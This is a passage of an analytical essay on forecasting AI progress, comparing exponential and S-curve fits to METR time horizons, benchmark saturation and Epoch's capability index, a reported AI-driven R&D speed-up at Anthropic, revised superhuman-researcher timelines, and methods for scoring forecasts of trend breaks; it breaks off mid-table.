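Ge and colleagues do not state the S-curve's ceiling, but METR's data give a good idea of it. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released five weeks after it, had a horizon of 109 minutes. Half the ceiling is therefore about 100 minutes. The fit to ten models gives a ceiling of roughly 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

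METR had already measured a model above that level. It published a time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the 15 models do not include Opus 4.5. When it is added to the ten-model fit, an exponential fits about as well as the best S-curve, and an S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 fits clearly worse. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one point did not disprove the ceiling. But the June 2025 inflection date was poorly determined, since adding one noisy point was enough to remove the evidence for it.

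Later measurements left less doubt. On 4 February 2026, the date on the preprint, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose time horizon Lee reports as about six hours. On 20 February it added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The table compares these measurements with forecasts for 4 February based on data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from eleven weeks before that date.

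| Forecast | Horizon in hours |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.9 |
| S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 | 3.1 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.8 |
| Doubling every 109 days | 4.7 |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (5 to 66) |

All four forecasts were too low, by much more than they differed from one another. Eleven weeks is less than half of METR's long-run doubling time, and over so short a period an exponential and an S-curve near its midpoint barely differ. The trend broke upward, or at least took a very large step up.

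The forecasts missed partly because they use the old task suite, while the measurement uses the new one. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase of any model. Raising the forecasts by the same 55% lifts the faster exponential to 7.3 hours and the S-curve's ceiling to 5.4 hours. METR also found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, because the model did unusually well on a few tasks that METR had published. With both adjustments, the faster exponential is about right. The S-curve's ceiling is still too low, though it now falls inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

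Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in May, with a horizon of roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at about four hours. So within three months of the preprint, a model's 80% horizon had passed the S-curve's original ceiling for the 50% horizon.

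People who expected exponential growth were also surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher looked back at forecasts made a month earlier, when the longest time horizon on record was Opus 4.5's five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By February, Opus 4.6 had covered more than half the distance between those two figures on a logarithmic scale, and the researcher's forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

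### Curves that fit equally well

The S-curve was one of several shapes that METR's data allowed. In February 2026, the statistician Jonas Moss reanalysed the data with a Bayesian model and found that four different trajectories fitted equally well but led to different forecasts.

Such forecasts can differ widely on when models will reach a one-month horizon. In a March 2025 report, METR expected that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. A working month is about 167 hours. All the paths below start from a 12-hour horizon in early February 2026.

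| Path | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | January 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | June 2027 |
| Doubling every 196 days | February 2028 |
| S-curve, initial doubling of 131 days, ceiling of 300 hours | November 2027 |
| S-curve, initial doubling of 131 days, ceiling of 150 hours | never |

The two S-curves initially grow at 96% and 92% of the rate of the exponential with the same doubling time. No horizon measurement is accurate enough to detect a difference that small, yet one curve crosses the threshold in 2027 and the other never does. The starting level also matters. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was five hours, the bottom of its interval, the three exponential dates would be about four to eight months later.

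### How reliable the horizons are

In March 2026, METR examined its own modelling choices, after correcting a mistake that had raised recent 50% horizons by up to about 20%. It found that the logistic curve was sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its altered record was strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

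Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Only about 230 tasks cover the whole range, so a handful of long ones largely determine the horizon of a leading model.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks that look longest, just as the highest marks in an exam go partly to lucky students. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

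These problems affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

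This is because the scale is logarithmic. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, so the line moves up but its slope stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can alter the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one that we can't check with the public data: METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would be underestimating recent progress.

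METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so each tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it.

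Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The best models' horizons passed through this range between GPT-4, in March 2023, and o1, at the end of 2024. Some of the growth in that period may be due more to the tasks than to improvement in the models.

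The spline predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line did, by all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. This improvement does not overturn the exponential trend. The calculation of horizons does not use release dates, so the method's assumptions about time cannot have produced the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

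METR's published horizons follow the models' ability scores more closely than they follow the horizons from the better-fitting spline. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may in effect be measuring ability, and that its numbers are useful for that even where they are not quite time horizons.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI ability has a valid scale. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or stalling, one needs a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If Lewis is right, METR and Ge and colleagues can both correctly describe how a particular number grows, but neither description applies to ability in general. Their forecasts of that number can still be right or wrong.

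### Slower progress or a suite that is too easy

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs many tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours and few that the best models could not do. Opus 4.6's interval already extended to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task.

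A suite in this state can make progress appear to level off when it hasn't. If METR had stopped reporting numbers above 16 hours, a chart of its results would have shown a rapid rise and then a row of models at the same height, which is what an S-curve looks like near its ceiling. The suite can also exaggerate progress, because a few extra successes on the longest tasks raise the estimate by hours. Lee raised the possibility that this had happened with Opus 4.6, whose result made progress appear to be accelerating. David Rein of METR warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

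New tasks may not solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relation between human time and difficulty to hold for tasks longer than a day. If difficulty rises steeply between 30 and 100 hours, horizons will grow more slowly even when models improve as fast as before, but if it stays flat, horizons will jump. A forecaster who sees the horizon trend bend at 50 hours should first check whether the models' ability scores bend too.

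Another way to check for a slowdown is to require more reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that Mythos Preview exhausted the suite only at the 50% level, with plenty of room left at 80%. Marcus meant this as a criticism, because a model that fails half the time is not reliable and the tasks cover only software. But that remaining room makes the 80% horizon useful for measuring growth. It rose from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, on the old suite, to about four hours for Mythos Preview. Changes in tasks and method account for part of that rise, and 80% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve, but nothing in the rise suggests a slowdown up to the spring of 2026.

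The two-component forecast is harder to judge than the single S-curve because its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by then the best models had reached the limit of the task suite. METR's November update, with its longer tasks, is evidence against a plateau. So is METR's finding, reported by Mother Jones in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), that AI development at Anthropic has become very roughly twice as fast. But a logistic curve still doubles after its inflection point, so growth in the second half of 2026 does not by itself rule out an inflection in June.

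The single S-curve failed because fitted inflection points tend to land near the latest data. It is only one forecast of one series, and the exponential forecasts made from the same data were also too low. Its failure rules out a ceiling of three and a half hours but gives very little evidence about higher ones. If the true ceiling were 1,000 hours, Opus 4.6 would have been at 1.2% of it, and the curve would have been about 1% below a pure exponential. That gap would be too small to detect, since the top of METR's interval for that model is 13 times the bottom.

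## Other AI trends: bounded tests, training curves and upward breaks

METR's time horizon can keep rising for as long as METR can find longer tasks. Scores on most AI tests, however, are percentages of questions answered correctly, so they have to level off at 100 or below. A forecaster therefore knows the ceiling of such a curve in advance, which is rare, but can learn little from its flattening about whether AI progress is slowing.

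### Scores that cannot pass 100%

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 44% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023 and GPT-4o reached 89% fourteen months later, so progress appeared to have almost stopped. Yubo Wang and colleagues then released MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions and up to ten answer options instead of four. GPT-4o scored 73% on the new test, 9 points more than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. On the old test, its lead had been about 2 points.

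An example shows how steady progress produces an S-curve. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every year, and each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7. The new test is three units harder than the old one.

| Year | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1% |
| 1 | 27% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 73% | 12% |
| 4 | 88% | 27% |
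| 5 | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | 98% | 73% |

Ability growth never slows in this example, but the yearly gain on the old test falls from 23 points to 3. Yearly gains on the new test are still increasing in year 5.

In year 3, the extrapolation rule forecasts an impossible 107% on the old test for the next year, and the break rule forecasts 73%. Extrapolating the odds, which are the score divided by its distance from 100%, works much better because they grow by the same factor each year on a logistic curve. The odds rose from 1 to 2.7 between years 2 and 3, so they should reach 7.4 in year 4, a score of 88%. Few real tests fit the curve this neatly, since guessing raises the lowest scores, and the ceiling is a few points below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.

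Saturated tests also break the historical record into short, unconnected trends. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that models master a new test almost as soon as it appears, and that scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old scores.

### Joining tests on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets around this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The index treats each score as the result of a model's ability C and a test's difficulty D:

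score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of α that best reproduce a large table of scores. Models that have taken more than one test put the tests on a common scale. In the example above, α is 1, and a model that scores 73% on the old test and 12% on the new one has odds of 2.7 and 0.14. Their natural logarithms are 1 and −2, so the new test must be three units harder. A later model that takes only the new test can then be compared with models that took only the old one.

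An index like this has no built-in ceiling, but it needs at least one test that the best models have not mastered. Its zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so one model can't meaningfully be called 10% more capable than another. A forecaster therefore has to extrapolate the gain in points instead of the growth factor. Doing so is still equivalent to the extrapolation rule if points measure the logarithm of something that grows exponentially. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

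Such conversions are risky beyond the range of the data. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted Claude Mythos Preview's index gain into 2.86 doublings of the 50% horizon in two months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so 2.86 doublings gives 87 hours. METR later measured roughly 16 hours for Mythos Preview, but that was the most it could measure reliably, so this result neither confirms nor rules out 87 hours.

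### S-curves for training runs

S-curve forecasts have worked well inside a single training run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning and fitted this curve to their progress:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve.

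The gain so far divided by the gain still to come equals (C/C_mid)^B, so the formula is a logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time. In a set of 16,000-hour runs, B was about 2 for the team's preferred recipe, ScaleRL, so doubling the compute multiplied the ratio by four. Each doubling of compute is therefore a lead time of two initial doublings, which is long enough for the extrapolation and break rules to produce sizable errors.

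In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to about 75 measurements from a run, taken between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and extrapolated it to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. For a larger model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the results followed it to 45,000. When they repeated one smaller run three times, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so the researchers suggest an error margin of 2 points.

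Another common curve, a power law in which the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, wrongly predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 74%, and the power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to data from late in the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours. The comparison slightly favors the S-curve, because its fit considered only ceilings between 45% and 80% and so could not have returned 100%. But its estimate of 64.5% is well inside that range and did not change when the early data were left out.

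Forecasting a training run is easier than forecasting AI progress as a whole because the model, the problems and the training method stay the same throughout. The forecaster also chooses how much compute to use instead of having to predict it. Khatri and colleagues also tested the model every 100 training steps on the same 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. By contrast, the 15 models in the S-curve fit to METR's time horizons came from different companies, used different methods and had one noisy measurement each.

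The results also show why a good forecast of one run is little help in predicting the next. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain that an accurate S-curve for the old recipe would have missed. The team's starting recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve cannot predict.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, which adds the same number of points for every doubling of compute and has no ceiling. Both fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. Forecasts for twice the compute were highly reliable in maths but varied more in coding and planning, because training on those tasks was noisier. According to the paper, the plateau usually appears so late that most teams with limited compute never reach it.

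The case B = 2 shows why both curves fit and why twice the compute is an easy test. Around the midpoint, one doubling of compute takes a model from one-third of its total gain to two-thirds. A straight line then predicts 100% after the next doubling and 133% after the one after that, while the S-curve gives 89% and 97%. The straight line is 12.5% too high after one doubling and 37.5% too high after two, so a test that stops at one doubling can miss most of the difference.

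### Faster progress at Anthropic

Recipes do change, and AI companies increasingly use AI to improve them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this has sped up Anthropic's R&D. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

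Both simple rules miss a break like this. In October 2025, the extrapolation rule would have forecast one more year of progress at the old rate. Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth, so that rule would have missed almost half of the gain, and the break rule would have missed all of it. METR's long-run rate for time horizons is 3.6-fold growth a year. If a quantity growing at that rate sped up by a factor of 1.9, it would grow about 11-fold in a year. The extrapolation rule's forecast would then be too low by a factor of about three, and the break rule's by a factor of about 11.

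The size of the acceleration depends on how one analyses the scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's alternative analyses gave acceleration factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

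The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the scores as a jump followed by more modest growth. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that, Ord finds progress 1.4 times as fast. Only a higher growth rate, not a one-off jump, would add to the gains forecast for every later year. Zvi accepts that a single jump at Mythos can be argued from public models alone, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

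Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgment. The public scores alone support an acceleration between 1.4 and 2 better than they support any exact figure.

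METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez adds that the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and that by August 2026 it was doing about a quarter of its research work from start to finish under human supervision. In informal polls, some staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave those answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and were estimating their own speed rather than the company's.

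According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. If they are right, progress should slow when spending growth does, whereas METR's explanation implies that better models will speed up the work on their successors.

### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

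The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened them only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also become dissatisfied with extrapolating time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an AI needs to replace human programmers. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend should speed up.

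In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimates that progress is about 1.9 times as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. If both are right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define it as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

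| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

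Four of the five rows extend a recent trend, so they are versions of the extrapolation rule. The dates agree fairly well, but several methods use Anthropic's own data or its employees' estimates, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. The earliest date comes from a model under which the current speed-up had been very unlikely, using only the few runs that happened to match it. Selecting those runs doesn't correct whatever made the others wrong. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

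Some of the methods don't account for AI speeding up its own development even more, which would make their dates too late, or for new obstacles, which would make them too early. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that shorter forecasts are warranted but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He warns that small changes in how quickly an exponential accelerates can move such dates a long way.

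Rodriguez describes continued acceleration as two years' worth of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If each stage takes half as long as the last, progress becomes infinite within two years, as population did in von Foerster's formula. But that formula was accurate for about 40 years, so an impossible ending does not show that the acceleration will stop soon.

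### Forecasts from compute and money

A forecaster can estimate the inputs that produce AI's results instead of extending the results themselves. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the compute used for AI has grown three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons have historically grown at about the same rate. If horizons keep growing in proportion to compute and compute growth falls to twofold a year, the doubling time for horizons will lengthen from about six and a half months to a year. A curve fitted to past horizons would show the slowdown only after it had happened.

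Input forecasts can also identify growth that cannot last. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, 3.75% of the compute it had used for the earlier stage of training. Compute for reinforcement learning could therefore grow 27-fold before it matched the earlier stage. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. At that pace, reinforcement learning would match the earlier stage in less than one and a half model generations, and further increases would then require a much larger total compute budget.

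*METR time horizons now 10x year* works out what would happen if this one-off source of growth ran out. Suppose horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months. Growth would slow without levelling off, and horizons would end up about ten times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that two straight-line trends, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best fit across three measures of ability. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves fitted each individual measure about as well. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration.

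Epoch AI could date the change but not isolate its cause, because within a few months companies had started using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and training models to write out their reasoning. Each has its own limits, so a forecaster has to consider them separately to estimate how long the faster trend will last.

A forecast based on known inputs can still fail if it leaves one out. A forecast based on the limits of reinforcement learning implied a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but by METR's estimate Anthropic's progress sped up in the year to October 2026. The missing input was probably research done by AI itself. METR found no evidence that limits on data, algorithms or the compute available for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its assessment several times as new information arrived and is not confident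 in it.

Money is easier to measure than ideas, and it pays for most of the other inputs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of 81-fold, which assumes that revenue will also triple in each of the next three quarters.

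The growth rate of total revenue can rise even if no company's growth rate does. If two companies have revenues of 90 and 10, and the larger grows threefold a year and the smaller tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up a growing share of the total. Todd notes that Anthropic's rising share has had this effect. The important question for 2027 is then whether Anthropic can keep growing so fast once it has few customers left to take from OpenAI.

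### Tests compared with work inside AI companies

Naam argues that all these trends exaggerate what AI can do in practice, citing data OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at tasks their own staff give them. At an 80% success rate, the models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI.

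Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's specialists can be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of about four and three, or two doublings at most. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon closes such gaps, since even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. If AI improves at the same rate on tests and real work, a 33-fold gap is a delay of less than two years at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

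Naam's more serious claim is that the rates differ. Between June and October 2026, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than the test-based forecasts implied. If this continues, the delay will keep growing. But four months is a short period, and staff may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

The best reply comes from Rodriguez, who says the difference between tests and real work "cuts both ways". METR pointed out that AI's scores on maths tests have not started rising much faster, even though models have begun solving Millennium Prize problems, which had defeated mathematicians for decades. Anyone who judged mathematical ability by those scores would have missed this progress. But well-specified proofs are unlike most office work, so the reply does not refute Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google. Those figures are good evidence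 that a four-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean an employee can hand over four hours of work, but they are much weaker evidence about growth.

OpenAI's monthly data could show fairly soon how fast the horizon is growing. If the 16-minute horizon doubles every 131 days, it will reach about an hour and 50 minutes in a year. If it takes twice as long to double, it will reach only 42 minutes.

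## How to score forecasts of trends that must end

Counting correct forecasts favours a forecaster who always predicts that a long-lasting trend will continue. If the trend ends in its tenth year, a forecaster who predicts each year that it will continue is right nine times, and one who predicts each year that it will end is right once. Both could have written all ten forecasts in advance without looking at any data, so neither record is evidence that the forecaster knew when the trend would end.

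### Why the share of correct forecasts misleads

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted, usually twice a day, whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
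| Finley predicted no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Within two months a critic, G. K. Gilbert, pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley clearly knew something about tornadoes, because 28 of his 100 tornado warnings were correct, and only about two would have been if he had spread them at random over the 2,803 cases.

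The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure the same year. It is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted minus the share of quiet cases with a false alarm. Finley predicted 55% of the tornadoes and gave false alarms in 3% of the quiet cases, so he scores 0.52. Someone who always predicts "no tornado" scores zero (0 − 0), as does someone who always predicts a tornado (1 − 1). Both forecasters of the ten-year trend also score zero.

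Peirce's measure still requires yes-or-no forecasts, which combine a judgment of how likely an event is with a judgment of how bad it would be to miss it. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, notes that Finley predicted tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred. Whether that was too often depends on how much harm a missed tornado does. CAWCR accepts that forecasters may deliberately predict a rare event more often than it occurs when missing it is expensive, as with fog at airports.

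If forecasters give probabilities instead, users can weigh them against their own costs. Suppose a company can prepare for the end of a trend for $1 million, and would lose $20 million if the trend ended and it was unprepared. It should prepare whenever the probability of the trend ending is above 5%, even if the trend will most likely continue.

### Judging forecasters only when something breaks

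After a crash or a slowdown, people look for whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is a bad way to find good forecasters. In its simulation, each of 10,000 outcomes is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know in advance and a larger part that nobody can. One forecaster knows the first part and predicts it. Another always predicts the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", also knows the first part but always adds 2.5 to it, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

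| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the knowable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes mostly occur when the unpredictable part happens to be large, so a forecaster who always predicts too high comes closest.

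The same thing happened with real forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. Of four models, the one that forecast GDP growth best over all quarters did worse than a simpler one in the quarters with the lowest growth. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which is absurd, since the earlier forecasts were made with less information.

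Lerch and colleagues find that the problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but the ends of trends rarely are. Someone who had predicted a fall in solar installations every year since 2010 would look impressive in 2026 to anyone who didn't check the earlier forecasts.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that selecting forecasts by outcome, such as scoring only those for years in which a trend broke, biases the evaluation. It also warns that forecasters who expect to be judged only after extreme events have a reason to exaggerate the probability of those events. The only remedy it offers is to score every forecast, including those for years in which nothing happened. Grouping forecasts by the probability they gave is safe. For example, one can take all the years in which someone gave a 30% chance of a break and check whether about 30% of them had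 one.

### Scoring a break hazard

A forecaster can state each year's break hazard, the chance that the trend ends in that year, instead of making a yes-or-no call. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A year with hazard h adds ln(1 − h) to the score if the trend continues and ln h if it ends. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

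For a trend that ends in year 10, a constant hazard therefore scores 9 ln(1 − h) + ln h.

| Hazard stated every year | Probability given to a break in year 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | minus infinity |
| 2% | 1.7% | −4.09 |
| 10% | 3.9% | −3.25 |
| 50% | 0.1% | −6.93 |
| 100% | 0 | minus infinity |

The first and last rows show the extrapolation rule and the break rule, taken literally. The first forecaster called a break impossible and was wrong in year 10, while the last called continued growth impossible and was wrong in year 1. Of all constant hazards, 10% scores best because the trend broke once in ten years. A forecaster who knew more about the timing could have done much better, scoring −0.87 by stating 2% for nine years and 50% in the tenth.

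The logarithmic score is proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome (1 for a break, 0 for none), is also proper and never infinite. But it barely distinguishes between low hazards. In the example, a hazard of 10% scores 0.90 and a hazard of zero scores 1.00, where lower is better.

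A proper score stops being proper if the evaluator gives break years extra weight. Suppose a manager counts them ten times as heavily as other years, and a forecaster believes the hazard is 10%. Lerch and colleagues cite a result showing that the forecaster gets the best expected score by multiplying each probability by its weight and rescaling, which means reporting 53%. If the manager scores only break years, the best report is 100%, and the break rule gets a perfect score.

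Even a proper score is a poor measure of skill when it comes from a single trend. The 50% forecaster would have had the best score in the table if the trend had ended in year 2, and the 2% forecaster would have if it had ended in year 50. The break in year 10 is only 2.3 times as probable under a hazard of 10% as under 2%, which is weak evidence for preferring the 10% forecaster.

Telling forecasters apart takes more trends. If the true hazard is 10%, a forecaster who always says 10% needs about four independent trends, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 over one who always says 2%, and nearly 30 to reach the same odds over one who always says 15%.

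### Lindy's law as a default hazard

Forecasters who know little about a trend still need a hazard to start from. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, suggests Lindy's law, under which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it ends within another s years is

s / (T + s)

He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. That gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it would end within two years. He offers this as a default for people who don't trust detailed models of AI progress, and argues that anyone who expects the trend to stop sooner should explain why.

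That is a fair demand, but the default doesn't much favour long extrapolations either. It gives a 50% chance that the trend ends within seven years, so anyone who extends the line that far without mentioning a break is omitting an outcome as likely as the one they predict.

The answer also depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
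|---|---|---|
| 2017, the date Alexander gives for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
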